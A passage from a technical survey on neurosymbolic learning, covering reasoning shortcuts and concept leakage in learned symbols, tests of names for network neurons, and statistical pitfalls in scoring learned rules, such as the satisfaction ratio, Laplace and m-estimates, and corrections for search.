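The direct remedy is to label some concepts as well as the answers. If the network uses the same classifier for both lamps, one photograph of a lamp known to be lit is enough to show that it has swapped lit and unlit. But in the worst case, a flexible network can fit the concept labels it is given and still misclassify every unlabeled combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

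Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, make a few concept labels go further. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, z. For each concept c, they average the lists of its labelled examples to get a prototype, p_c. The probability that a new image shows c is proportional to

exp(−‖z − p_c‖²),

so it falls quickly as the distance between the image and the prototype grows. Every unlabelled image then has to satisfy the rules and also resemble the examples of the concepts that the network assigns to it.

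This method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96 on the digit task and from 0.25 to 0.94 on the shapes task, using one labelled image per concept. On real dashcam images, where the researchers annotated 126 images with 21 concepts each, F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the scores varied between runs by about as much. The method assumes that images of the same concept form separate clusters, which is much more plausible for handwritten digits than for traffic. On the shapes task, leaving two concepts without any labelled image cut the score from 0.94 to 0.42.

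Other remedies did little on their own for DeepProbLog's digits. Requiring the network to redraw the image from its symbols gave a concept F1 of 0.07. Encouraging it to use all the symbols gave 0.01, and so did labelling every 4 and 9. Redrawing fails because it only requires different digits to have different symbols. A decoder could draw the two lamps perfectly from inverted symbols once it learned that "a" means dark. Combining all three remedies gave 0.98, but only 0.35 with another method of enforcing the rules. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead tied each output of the network to exactly one logical symbol. This reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit task compared with methods that use soft probabilities.

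A second task can help if its rules break the symmetry. Suppose each photograph of the two lamps also has a label for "at least one is lit". When both lamps are lit, the inverted network outputs neither symbol and gets the new label wrong. The number of shortcuts falls from 15 to 3, and to none if the network reads each lamp separately and in the same way. The second task must be chosen carefully, though. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, predicting the product of the two digits as well as their sum does not remove every shortcut, although Marconato and colleagues say it does. A network could still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, since the order of the digits affects neither the sum nor the product. A third label for which digit is larger would fix this.

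Without more labels, researchers can train several networks and compare their symbols. If two networks both predict the labels perfectly but disagree about lamp a, at least one is wrong. If the networks agree, they may all have found the same shortcut. A single network could in principle represent this uncertainty by giving equal probability to "only a" and "only b" when one lamp is lit. But many systems treat the symbols as independent, so giving each lamp a probability of 0.5 also gives "both" and "neither" a probability of 0.25 each, which makes the system unsure of the label too. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears that averages five to ten networks, each trained to find a different solution, so that the average is uncertain only about the concepts they disagree about.

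### When a score carries more than its name

Checking concepts against annotations can also miss *concept leakage*, where a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't describe. This can happen because many systems pass on a score between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that concept bottleneck models remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce.

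Suppose a panel is positive when lamps a and c are both lit, but the system has no symbol for c. The network could score a at 0.95 when both lamps are lit, 0.6 when only a is lit, and 0.05 when a is dark. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy for a is 100%. The rule "if a scores above 0.8, then positive" also has a satisfaction ratio of 100%. A reader would think the rule means that the panel is positive when a is clearly lit, and would not learn that c matters.

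Rounding the scores exposes the leak. The rule becomes "if a, then positive", and if c is lit half the time regardless of a, the rule's satisfaction ratio drops to 50%. A large drop after rounding doesn't always mean leakage, because a score can also reflect uncertainty about a blurred photograph. Comparing photographs that differ only in lamp c would distinguish the two explanations.

### Names for a network's own detectors

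In some systems, the symbols start without names. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) builds its rules from numbered kernels in the last convolutional layer of an image network. A rule might be "the image belongs to class 2 if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not". A kernel counts as active if its response to an image exceeds a cut-off based on the average and spread of its responses to the training images. The rules replace all the later layers of the network.

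To name a kernel, the program finds the ten images that the kernel responds to most strongly and keeps only the regions that caused the response. People have already labelled each pixel in these images with the object it belongs to, so the program can score each object by how much of the regions it fills. If the program accepts every object within 0.1 of the top score, and cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the kernel becomes "cabinets1 door1". Kernel 54 might become "bathtub", which makes the rule containing it read like common sense.

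Wentworth's argument implies that we can't tell from the rules' accuracy or counts whether "bathtub" is a good name for a kernel. Padalkar and colleagues tested the names on correctly classified test images by checking whether a named object was visible in the region that activated the kernel. A kernel passed if any one of its named objects was visible, so kernels with more names passed more easily, and the pass rate rose as they allowed more names. The test also ignored images in which a bathtub was present but the kernel stayed inactive.

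In 2025, Padalkar and Gupta extended the approach to vision transformers, image networks without such kernels. They added a layer of units trained so that only a few are active at once, and passed the units' on-off states to the same rule learner.

### Testing the names on new images

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, tested names more strictly. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and examined the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. For each neuron, a logic program searched about two million Wikipedia categories for a label that separated images activating the neuron strongly from those activating it weakly or not at all. The researchers then collected new images by searching Google for the label, and confirmed the label if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron.

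Each of the 50 labels sorted at least 96% of the original images correctly, but only 20 were confirmed. The label "paper towels, jar" for neuron 60 sorted 99.9% of the original images correctly, but none of the new images activated the neuron. With millions of candidate labels, some will fit any small collection of images by luck.

Even a confirmed label can be a poor name, because the 80% test ignores how often the neuron responds to other things. Neuron 43 passed as "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road, because it responded to 95.5% of the new images of central reservations. But it also responded to 85.0% of the images of other things, including 99.4% of images of mountains. Neuron 1 was more specific, responding to 88.7% of images of pedestrian crossings and 28.9% of the others. But it also passed under the label "street scene", which GPT-4 had proposed, so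 the test doesn't show which name is right.

Dalal and colleagues did look at responses to other images in two further analyses. In the first, which used images they had held back, 19 of the 20 confirmed neurons responded significantly more strongly to images of their label. In the second, they calculated an "error margin", the share of images *without* the named object that activate a neuron above a given level. For neuron 62 and "buffet", it was 12.4% at a fifth of the neuron's maximum response. They conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections at this level are wrong, but this doesn't follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. If 100 out of 10,000 photographs showed a buffet, there would be about 1,225 false detections and at most 84 correct ones, so about 94% of detections would be wrong. The margin also rose to 25.8% on a second set of images.

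A group of neurons distinguished skyscrapers more accurately than a single neuron did. Neuron 22 responded to 54.9% of images that did not come from a search for skyscrapers. Neuron 22 and three other neurons linked to skyscrapers responded together to only 13.1% of those images, but to 80.6% of the skyscraper images. The network's information about skyscrapers seems to be spread over several neurons. If so, when each condition in a rule uses one neuron, the conditions will often have no accurate short name.

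### Evidence that a symbol is well grounded

Marconato and colleagues think these systems can still be usable despite shortcuts. If someone needs only accurate labels that obey the rules, on data like the training data, the symbols' meanings don't matter. For other purposes, people can at least check a named symbol against what it is supposed to represent, such as "pedestrian" against actual pedestrians, which they can't do with an unnamed unit. If a network has only swapped or inverted its symbols, a few annotated images are enough to rename them correctly, but renaming can't separate two concepts that the network has merged.

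The basic test for lamp a would be to take new photographs, record the state of each lamp, and check that the network usually outputs "a" when the lamp is lit and rarely when it is dark. Both rates matter, as neuron 43 shows. The photographs should include combinations of lamps missing from the training data. Switching one lamp at a time and checking that only its own symbol changes would reveal a symbol that had been tracking a different lamp. Rounding the scores and checking whether the rules still work would test for leakage.

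These tests are easy for lamps and computer-generated scenes, where a researcher can add or remove a pedestrian. With real dashcam footage, someone has to annotate the images by hand. Marconato and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models could supply concept labels more cheaply, since they have learned from huge numbers of captioned images. But they warn that such models can misidentify even basic visual concepts, so researchers would need to check the models' labels against a sample annotated by people.

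## What the ratio of satisfied to applicable samples measures and omits

A rule may be false even when its symbols mean what their names suggest. The usual check is the satisfaction ratio, the number of satisfied samples divided by the number of applicable ones. It estimates how often the rule will be right on new samples that meet its conditions. Some systems rely on it almost entirely to decide which rules are correct.

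### A filter built on the ratio

Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022) describe one such system, the differentiable first-order rule learner (DFOL), in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*. Its rules contain variables, as in "if X is the mother of Z and Z is the mother of Y, then X is a grandparent of Y", so a sample is one way of replacing the variables with particular people or places. Training produces a table of numbers with a row for each rule and a column for each possible condition. To extract rules, the program applies several cut-offs between 0 and 1 to each row and, for each one, keeps the conditions whose numbers exceed it, so a single row can produce several candidate rules.

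For each candidate rule, the program calculates the satisfaction ratio, which Gao and colleagues call precision. A rule enters the final set if its ratio reaches a threshold called the "soundness filter". They set the threshold to 1 for small problems such as family trees, but lower it to 0.3 for real knowledge bases because missing facts can make a correct rule appear to fail.

They describe a rule with a ratio of 1 as correct. One of their datasets records which of 252 places lie inside or next to which others. Three of the rules that DFOL learned for "X is in Y" have a ratio of 1:

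| Conditions | Satisfied / applicable |
|---|---|
| X is in Z, and Z is in Y | 195 / 195 |
| X is in Z, Z is in Y, and Y is in Z | 7 / 7 |
| X is in Z, Z is in Y, and Z is in X | 2 / 2 |

All three rules pass the filter with the same score, but only the first makes geographic sense. The other two require each of two places to lie inside the other, so their successes must come from some oddity in the data. They are also redundant, because each adds a condition to the first rule and can apply only where the first rule does.

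### How much a perfect record proves

If a rule is right on a share p of the samples it could apply to, it will be right on n independent samples in a row with probability pⁿ. Suppose we rule out every value of p for which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The lowest value left is

0.05^(1/n),

which is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for a perfect record.

| Record | Lower bound |
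|---|---|
| 2 / 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 / 4 | 0.47 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.74 |
| 59 / 59 | 0.95 |
| 195 / 195 | 0.98 |

In the made-up problem, the true rule on x1 and x2 was right on all 4 validation samples it applied to. Its lower bound of 0.47 is below the base rate of 0.5, so at this level of confidence the validation set doesn't show that the rule beats guessing. The accidental rule on x4, x5 and x6 was right on both samples it applied to, which gives a lower bound of only 0.22. A lower bound of 0.95 requires 59 successes without a failure. The true rule applies to a quarter of samples, so it would need about 236 validation samples instead of 16. The accidental rule applies to one in eight, so it would need about 472 for the same number of trials, and it would almost certainly fail early on.

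The bound assumes that someone picked the rule before looking at the samples. In training, the accidental rule was right 5 times out of 5, which gives a bound of 0.55, above its true rate of 0.5. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row once in 32 attempts, so a program that tries many rules will find some that match the training samples by chance. Training counts therefore need a correction for the number of rules tried.

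The samples must also be independent, and counts for rules with variables often break this assumption. Gao and colleagues ran DFOL on data about 14 countries. One rule about intergovernmental organisations has three conditions on countries X and Y and is right in 29 of 35 cases. A second rule adds the condition that some country Z has a certain link to Y, and it is right in 280 of 336 cases. But 14 countries form only 182 ordered pairs. The program counts the same pair again for every Z that fits, so the second rule has almost ten times as many cases without any new pairs.

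### Comparing a rule with the base rate

A ratio of 95% is uninformative if 95% of all samples are positive. *Lift* corrects for this by dividing the satisfaction ratio by the base rate. A lift of 1 means the head is no more common among the applicable samples than among all samples. In the made-up problem, the true rule and the accidental rule both have a lift of 1 / 0.5 = 2 in training and in validation, so lift doesn't distinguish them either.

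A rule can also have a low ratio but a high lift. In the car data that Fürnkranz uses, 2 of the 18 people drive a family car, a base rate of 11%. Of the 8 people with children, 2 drive one, or 25%. The rule "if the person has children, then family car" is therefore wrong three times out of four, but its lift is 2.25. Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate. This maximum is 2 in the made-up problem and 9 for family cars, so comparing the lifts of rules with different heads can be misleading.

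Lift takes no account of sample size, since 1 out of 1 gives the same lift as 1,000 out of 1,000. CN2, a widely used rule learner, can apply a significance test that does. The test compares the observed number of samples in each class with the number expected from the base rate:

2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected).

The true rule's ten training samples are all positive, compared with the five expected from the base rate, so its score is 2 × 10 × ln 2 = 13.9. The accidental rule scores 6.9. CN2 usually requires significance at the 99% level, a threshold of 6.6, so both rules pass. But the threshold is a large-sample approximation and is inaccurate for samples this small. The exact chance of five positives out of five is 1 in 32, about three times the intended 1 in 100.

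### Measures that combine the ratio with coverage

Rule learners often replace the satisfaction ratio with a measure that penalises rules with few applicable samples. In the formulas for these measures, a is again the number of satisfied samples, and b is the number of applicable samples on which the head is false.

The *Laplace estimate* is

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2).

The Laplace estimate adds two imaginary samples to the count, one success and one failure. Fürnkranz compares a rule that is right on 1 sample out of 1 with a rule that is right on 99 out of 99. Both have a ratio of 100%, but one added failure would lower the first to 50% and the second only to 99%. Their Laplace estimates are 0.67 and 0.99. The estimate can also rank rules differently from the ratio. Among DFOL's rules about countries, one with four conditions is right in 1 case out of 1, and a simple one about accusations is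 right in 15 out of 20. The simple rule has the lower ratio but the higher Laplace estimate, 0.73 against 0.67.

The *m-estimate* is

(a + m × base rate) / (a + b + m).

The m-estimate adds m imaginary samples with the same share of positives as the whole dataset (the base rate). The estimate for a rule with few applicable samples therefore stays close to the base rate, and a larger m means that more samples are needed to move it away. With m = 2 and a base rate of 1/2, the m-estimate equals the Laplace estimate.

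*Weighted relative accuracy* is

coverage × (satisfaction ratio − base rate),

with coverage as a share of all samples. Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup Discovery with CN2-SD*, use it to look for large groups in which the head is unusually common. A rule gets a score of 0 if it does no better than the base rate, and a score close to 0 if it rarely applies.

The table compares these measures on the training set of the made-up problem. It includes the crude rule "if x1 = 1, then positive", which is right on 15 of the 20 samples it covers. The m-estimate uses m = 22.5.

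| | x1 and x2 | x4, x5 and x6 | x1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied / applicable | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 15 / 20 |
| Lift | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 95% lower bound | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Laplace estimate | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| m-estimate | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| True rate on new samples | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The Laplace estimate scores the accidental rule well above the crude one, although the crude rule will be right more often on new samples. The m-estimate ranks all three rules correctly. Weighted relative accuracy ranks the accidental rule last but scores the other two equally, because the crude rule covers twice as many samples, which offsets its failures.

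Weighted relative accuracy also has the same values in the validation set, which has only 16 samples: 0.125 for the true rule and 0.0625 for the accidental one. It depends on proportions, not counts, so it favours rules that apply widely but doesn't reflect how much data there is. The Laplace estimates fall from 0.92 to 0.83 for the true rule and from 0.86 to 0.75 for the accidental one.

Janssen and Fürnkranz, in *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics*, tested which measure leads to the most accurate rule sets. Their program built each rule one condition at a time, always adding the condition with the best score. They used 27 datasets to find the best value of m, the parameter of the m-estimate, which was about 22.5, and then tested the measures on 30 other datasets.

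| Measure that guided the search | Average accuracy | Average number of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction ratio | 76.2% | 128 |
| Laplace estimate | 76.9% | 117 |
| m-estimate (m ≈ 22.5) | 78.7% | 46 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 75.8% | 12 |

The m-estimate beat the plain ratio on 24 of the 30 datasets. Searching for a high ratio tends to produce long rules that each cover a few samples perfectly, while weighted relative accuracy produces overly general rules. But the m-estimate's advantage depends partly on the learning program. When Janssen and Fürnkranz put it into CN2, it did slightly worse than CN2's usual Laplace estimate.

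These experiments measure how well whole rule sets predict, not how many of their rules are true. Janssen and Fürnkranz also point out that every measure of this kind gives the same score to rules with the same counts. If the coin tosses had produced ten applicable samples for the accidental rule, all positive, none of the measures would have distinguished it from the true rule.

### When a rule seldom applies

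The satisfaction ratio leaves out vacuous satisfaction, which is most misleading when a rule seldom applies. Suppose a rule applies to two of the 16 validation samples and is wrong on both. Its satisfaction ratio is 0%, but in formal logic it is true on the other 14 samples, or 87.5% of the total, because its body is false there. A rule with contradictory conditions would be true in this sense on all 16 samples, because it never applies.

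A neural network can exploit this during training if researchers penalise it for breaking a rule. Such penalties often use truth values between 0 and 1 instead of plain true and false. If x is the truth value of the body and y that of the head, one common formula for the truth of the rule is

1 − x + xy.

Suppose the rule is "if there is a pedestrian, then stop", and a network gives stopping a truth value of 0. Lowering its confidence that there is a pedestrian from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the truth of the rule from 0.5 to 0.9, so the network can reduce its penalty without learning to stop. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) calls this *implication bias* and finds it widespread in systems that use fuzzy logic. Someone who looked only at the penalty would think the network had learned the rule. Counting the applicable samples as well would show that it had mostly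 stopped recognising pedestrians.

If a rule applies to no samples, its satisfaction ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) note this in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, which covers networks that classify sequences of measurements. One of their example rules predicts a failure if the temperature at step 10 is above 50 and the pressure at step 11 is below 10. If no test sequence meets these conditions, the rule's coverage is 0 and its "confidence" is undefined. Confidence here is the share of applicable samples on which the network's output, rather than the true label, matches the rule's head, so it measures fidelity. To discourage such narrow rules, they reduce a rule's score if its coverage is below 1%.

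In small datasets, rules often have zero coverage. A rule with six conditions on the irrelevant attributes x4 to x9 applies to one sample in 64 on average, so there is a 78% chance that it applies to none of the 16 validation samples. When Janssen and Fürnkranz studied how training counts predict test performance, they left out rules that covered no test samples, arguing that such rules do no harm because they can't affect test accuracy. But such a rule can still mislead a reader who applies it to a new case.

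Some measures produce a number even when a rule has no applicable samples. The Laplace estimate is then 1/2, and the m-estimate equals the base rate. A Laplace estimate of 0.5 could therefore describe a rule that was right on 50 of 100 applicable samples, or one that had no applicable samples.

### Facts missing from the data

Every sample in the made-up problem has a label, but a knowledge graph contains only some of the true facts. If a rule predicts a fact that isn't in the graph, the satisfaction ratio counts it as a failure, whether the rule is wrong or the graph is incomplete.

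Missing facts can change the ratio considerably, as they do for the rule "if X is in Z and Z is in Y, then X is in Y". In one version of the data about places, the rule is satisfied in 187 of 231 applicable samples, or 81%. The rule is true of geography, so the 44 failures are almost certainly due to gaps in the data. In a harder version, from which the designers of the task removed more facts, the rule is satisfied in all 195 applicable samples. Removing facts can raise the ratio because a rule no longer applies when a fact in its *body* is missing, so a case that would have been a failure is no longer counted.

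DFOL's threshold of 0.3 allows for gaps like these, but it also admits false rules. The rule "If X borders Z and Z is in Y, then X is in Y" passed with 723 correct cases out of 1,067, or 68%, even though it is false, because neighbouring countries can be on different continents. Neither the 68% nor the 81% shows whether the failures come from the rule or from the data.

Programs that search knowledge graphs for rules often calculate a second ratio, based on the *partial completeness assumption*. This says that if the graph contains at least one fact of the relevant kind about X, it contains all of them. Take the rule "if X is married to Y and Y lives in Z, then X lives in Z", and suppose that it applies to ten people:

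| What the graph contains about where X lives | People | Standard confidence | Partial-completeness confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted city | 4 | success | success |
| Only a different city | 1 | failure | failure |
| Nothing | 5 | failure | left out |
| Result | 10 | 4 / 10 = 40% | 4 / 5 = 80% |

If each person lives in one city, the true figure could be anything from 40% to 90%, depending on where the other five live.

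The assumption works best for relations with a single value, such as a person's place of birth. It works less well for a person's children, because the graph may contain only one of two, and a correct prediction of the other would count as wrong. It also fails when entries are missing for a reason. Suppose a graph contains 100 artists and lists awards for 20 of them. The standard confidence of "if X is an artist, then X has won an award" is 20%. The second ratio leaves out the other 80 artists and is 100%, even if most of them have never won anything. *Completeness-aware Rule Learning from Knowledge Graphs* gives the belief that all artists have won an award as an example of what incomplete data can lead to. It proposes using information about which parts of the graph are complete to score rules. For example, if we know that someone has two children and the graph names both, a prediction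 of a third is wrong.

A similar omission may have inflated the ratio for one of DFOL's family rules, which is that X is Y's son if Y is X's father. The task lists six children and their fathers, but three of the children are daughters, so the rule is right in only three of six cases. Gao and colleagues set the threshold to 1, yet their printed solution includes the rule. This is probably because DFOL builds its training samples only from people who appear as sons in the examples, so the daughters are not counted. The test score, which Gao and colleagues call accuracy, would not have revealed the mistake either. It is the share of true facts in the test set that the rules predict, and a rule that labels every child a son will include all the sons.

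### Rules used together

The three true rules in the made-up problem each apply to ten training samples, for a total of 30, but there are only 20 positive samples. The five in which x1, x2 and x3 are all 1 meet the conditions of all three rules, so the total includes them three times. Lavrač and colleagues avoid this with a measure called overall support, which counts each correctly covered sample once.

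Counts for individual rules don't show how much the whole set covers. Lavrač and colleagues compare two sets of three rules, in which every rule has a ratio of 100%. In the first set, each rule covers a different third of the positive samples, so the set covers them all. In the second, all three rules cover the same third. Every rule has the same ratio and coverage in both sets, but the second set misses two-thirds of the positive samples.

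Counts also depend on whether the rules form a set or a list. In a rule list, counts usually include only samples that earlier rules did not cover. If the three true rules form a list, their training counts are 10 out of 10, 5 out of 5 and 5 out of 5, and the last two then match the accidental rule's count.

Counting the samples that *only* one rule covers is more informative. Each of the three true rules has five such samples. If we add the accidental rule to the set, it has none, because its five training samples are all positive and the true rules already cover them. Adding it leaves accuracy at 100% on both the training and validation sets. But it would apply to one in eight new samples and be wrong on half of those, so about one new sample in 16 would be a false positive. We can tell from this count that the accidental rule is superfluous only because the set also contains the true rules.

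The default at the end of a rule set also has a satisfaction ratio, though authors don't always report it. When the only rule is "if x1 and x2, then positive", the default "otherwise, negative" applies to 30 training samples and is right on 20. A reader who sees only the rule's ratio of 100% would not know that a third of the remaining samples get the wrong answer. In Fürnkranz's car data, the rule list misclassifies one of the six people in the test set, and that error comes from the default.

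Rules in an unordered set can also disagree. In Fürnkranz's car data, two rules make different predictions for a married man with a university education. In training, the first rule applied to four people with sports cars and one with a mini, and the second applied to two people with minis. CN2 adds up the people, which gives four for the sports car and three for the mini, so it predicts a sports car. Averaging the two rules' percentages instead gives the sports car (80% + 0%) / 2 = 40% and the mini (20% + 100%) / 2 = 60%, which predicts a mini, the car the man drives. The prediction therefore depends on the voting scheme as well as on the rules and their counts.

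### Two lists without errors

Fürnkranz and colleagues learned two rule lists for identifying the poisonous mushrooms in a dataset of 8,124, of which 3,916 are poisonous. Both lists are perfect, as are the individual rules in them. The usual version of the Laplace estimate led to short rules, and an inverted version, which puts more weight on keeping positive samples covered, led to long ones.

| | Usual version | Inverted version |
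|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11 | 7 |
| Conditions in total | 13 | 35 |
| Poisonous mushrooms covered | 3,916 | 3,916 |
| Edible mushrooms covered | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions in the largest rule | foul odour | white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring, silky stalk above the ring |
| Record of the largest rule | 2,160 / 2,160 | 2,192 / 2,192 |
| Record of the smallest rule | 1 / 1 | 44 / 44 |

The counts give some reason to prefer the second list. Its smallest rule has a lower bound of 0.93, while the smallest rule in the first list, that a mushroom with a conical cap is poisonous, is based on a single mushroom and has a lower bound of 0.05. But the largest rule in each list has a lower bound above 0.99, and the two score almost the same on every other measure, although only one of them mentions smell.

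Fürnkranz and colleagues think that the longer rules look more convincing. Whether either rule picks out something connected with the poison, or only features that happen to occur together in this collection, depends on facts about mushrooms. A mushroom that the two lists classified differently would help answer the question, but the collection has none, because both lists classify all 8,124 mushrooms correctly.

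## Why searching for rules inflates training counts, and what validation data corrects

Rule learners compare hundreds or even millions of candidate rules and keep the ones with the best scores. Some candidates score well partly by luck, and these are more likely to be kept, so the selected rules tend to do worse on new samples than they did in training. This happens even though the satisfaction ratio is a fair estimate for any single rule chosen in advance.

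### Flawless rules from coin tosses

In the made-up problem, there are 35 ways to choose three of the seven irrelevant attributes, x4 to x10, and a rule can require each of the three to be 1 or 0. That gives 35 × 2³ = 280 three-condition rules that predict "positive", and each is right half the time on new samples.

Suppose we draw 40 training samples independently at random. A given rule applies to one sample in eight and is wrong on half of those, so it fails on any one sample with probability 1/16. The chance that it gets through all 40 without failing is (15/16)⁴⁰, or 7.6%. This includes the 0.5% chance, (7/8)⁴⁰, that the rule never applies at all. The expected number of rules that apply at least once and never fail is therefore

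280 × [(15/16)⁴⁰ − (7/8)⁴⁰] ≈ 20.

On a validation set of 16 new samples, these 20 rules divide as follows:

- about 5 apply at least once and never fail, because 20 × [(15/16)¹⁶ − (7/8)¹⁶] ≈ 4.8
- about 2 have no applicable sample, because 20 × (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 2.4
- the other 13 or so fail at least once.

Someone who insisted on a ratio of 100% in both sets would still keep about five worthless rules. (The training and validation sets in the made-up problem have exactly as many positive samples as negative ones, which lowers the three expected counts slightly, from 20, 5 and 2 to 18, 4 and 2.)

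The accidental rule on x4, x5 and x6 did better than most of these, with 5 out of 5 in training and 2 out of 2 in validation. A rule picked in advance would do at least that well in only about one dataset in 1,000. Among 280 candidate rules, an average of 0.27 per dataset would do so, which means a search could find one in up to about 27% of datasets.

Longer rules make the problem worse because there are more of them, and each applies to fewer samples, so it has fewer chances to fail. The table shows the expected number of flawless rules that use only the irrelevant attributes.

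| Conditions in the rule | Possible rules | Flawless in training | Also flawless in validation | No applicable validation sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 280 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 560 | 115 | 28 | 41 |
| 5 | 672 | 169 | 30 | 102 |

### How far the ratios mislead

Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2006) measured this effect in *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*. They built 300 artificial datasets in which they knew how often any rule would be right. Each dataset had ten binary attributes, five of them irrelevant. For every combination of the other five, they set a random probability that a sample was positive. They then generated 1,024 samples per dataset, one for each combination of the ten attributes, and drew the labels from those probabilities.

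A standard search program learned one rule from each dataset. It scored candidates with the m-estimate, which equals the raw satisfaction ratio when m = 0 and moves closer to the base rate as m grows. The last row of the table shows a correction that Možina and colleagues developed.

| Score | Average true rate of the chosen rules | Rank correlation between score and true rate | Mean squared error of the score |
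|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 (raw ratio) | 68% | 0.00 | 0.119 |
| m = 2 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.074 |
| m = 10 | 68% | 0.68 | 0.027 |
| m = 20 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.015 |
| m = 50 | 67% | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| m = 100 | 66% | 0.65 | 0.010 |
| Extreme value correction | 68% | 0.83 | 0.007 |

With the raw ratio, the program could always find a rule that scored 100% on the training data, but on average these rules were right only 68% of the time. Since they all had the same ratio, it could not be used to tell which ones were better. The mean squared error of 0.119 corresponds to a typical error of about 34 percentage points, compared with 9 points for m = 50.

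A larger m in the m-estimate made the scores more realistic but did not lead the program to better rules. It also lowered all the scores by roughly the same amount, so they remained too high for weak rules and became too low for strong ones. The inflation comes from comparing many rules, and the m-estimate does not adjust for how many the program compared.

### Correcting the record of the best rule

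Extreme value correction estimates how much of a rule's score comes from the search. Možina and colleagues illustrate it with a dataset of 20 samples, half of them positive. The program has found a two-condition rule that covers 10 samples and is right on 8 of them, a ratio of 80%. The correction has four steps:

1. *Score the rule.* The score is the one from CN2's significance test, 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected), but summed over all four cells: positive and negative samples inside and outside the rule. The observed counts are 8, 2, 2 and 8, and the expected count is 5 in each cell, so the score is 7.7.
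2. *Find out how often the search would do this well on random data.* The program shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between attributes and label, then searches again and records the best score. It repeats this about 100 times. Best scores of this kind follow a known curve, the Gumbel distribution. In the example its location is 3 and its scale is 2, so the chance of a best score of at least 7.7 is 1 − exp(−exp(−(7.7 − 3) / 2)), or about 9%.
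3. *Find the score that would be equally surprising without a search.* The score of a single rule picked in advance follows a different curve, the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. On random data, such a rule has a 9% chance of scoring at least 2.9.
4. *Turn that score back into a ratio.* Možina and colleagues calculate that a rule covering 10 samples would score 2.9 if it were right on 6.95 of them. The corrected ratio is therefore 69.5%.

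The search causes the difference between the second and third steps. A single rule picked in advance would score 7.7 or more in about one in 180 random datasets, but the search finds such a rule in about one in 11.

In 2019 the researchers generalised the method to other learning programs that pick the best of many candidates. They also accounted for the program ignoring rules that do worse than the base rate. This adjustment doubles the 9% to 18% and lowers the corrected ratio in the example to 65%. On 39 real datasets, the corrected ratios were closer to the rules' performance on held-out samples than those of six other methods, and the rules were about as accurate as the best of the others.

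Their analysis also shows why no fixed discount would work. In one test, each of 1,000 attributes matched the label 70% of the time, and the best of them happened to match it in 88 of 100 samples. A correction designed for equally good candidates lowered this estimate to 69%. But if one candidate is much better than the rest, the search would select it even without luck, so its training count needs hardly any correction.

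Many programs remove the samples a rule covers before searching for the next rule, which leaves fewer chances to find a rule that fits by luck. A correction based on the full dataset is then too strict for later rules, and repeating the shuffling after every rule would take too long.

### Shuffling the labels

A simpler test, called a *permutation test*, uses only the shuffling step. If the best rule from the real data scores higher than the best rule from almost every shuffled copy, luck in the search is unlikely to explain its score.

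*Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Zhang and Wong, 2011) compares it with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of rules tested. Both methods start from a p-value for each rule, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the rule's body had nothing to do with the label.

In the made-up problem, the accidental rule's 5 out of 5 in training has a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, while the true rule's 10 out of 10 has a p-value of 0.0004. But there are 1,160 possible rule bodies with up to three conditions on the ten attributes, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 1,160, or about 0.00004. Both the accidental rule and the true rule fail to meet it.

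The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because it treats every rule as equally likely to reach a low p-value by chance. Most of the 1,160 bodies have three conditions and cover about five samples, and a rule that covers five samples can't have a p-value below 0.047. A permutation test accounts for this. Liu and colleagues shuffle the labels many times, record the lowest p-value in each shuffled copy, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of the copies contain a rule that passes. In their experiments, this detected more of the real rules than a direct adjustment such as Bonferroni or a test on held-out data. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) also recommends resampling for pattern searches, where Bonferroni would miss most real discoveries.

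In *The Logic of Factor Portfolios*, Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026) applied a permutation test to a search for stock-picking rules. They started with twelve yes-or-no statements about a stock, such as whether its recent returns put it in the top half of the market, and combined up to four of them in every possible way with AND, OR and NOT. This gave about 16 million distinct rules. They scored each rule on data from 1973 to 2004 by its t-statistic, which is its average return divided by the uncertainty in that average. Then they shuffled the returns among the stocks within each month and reran the whole search, repeating both steps 10,000 times.

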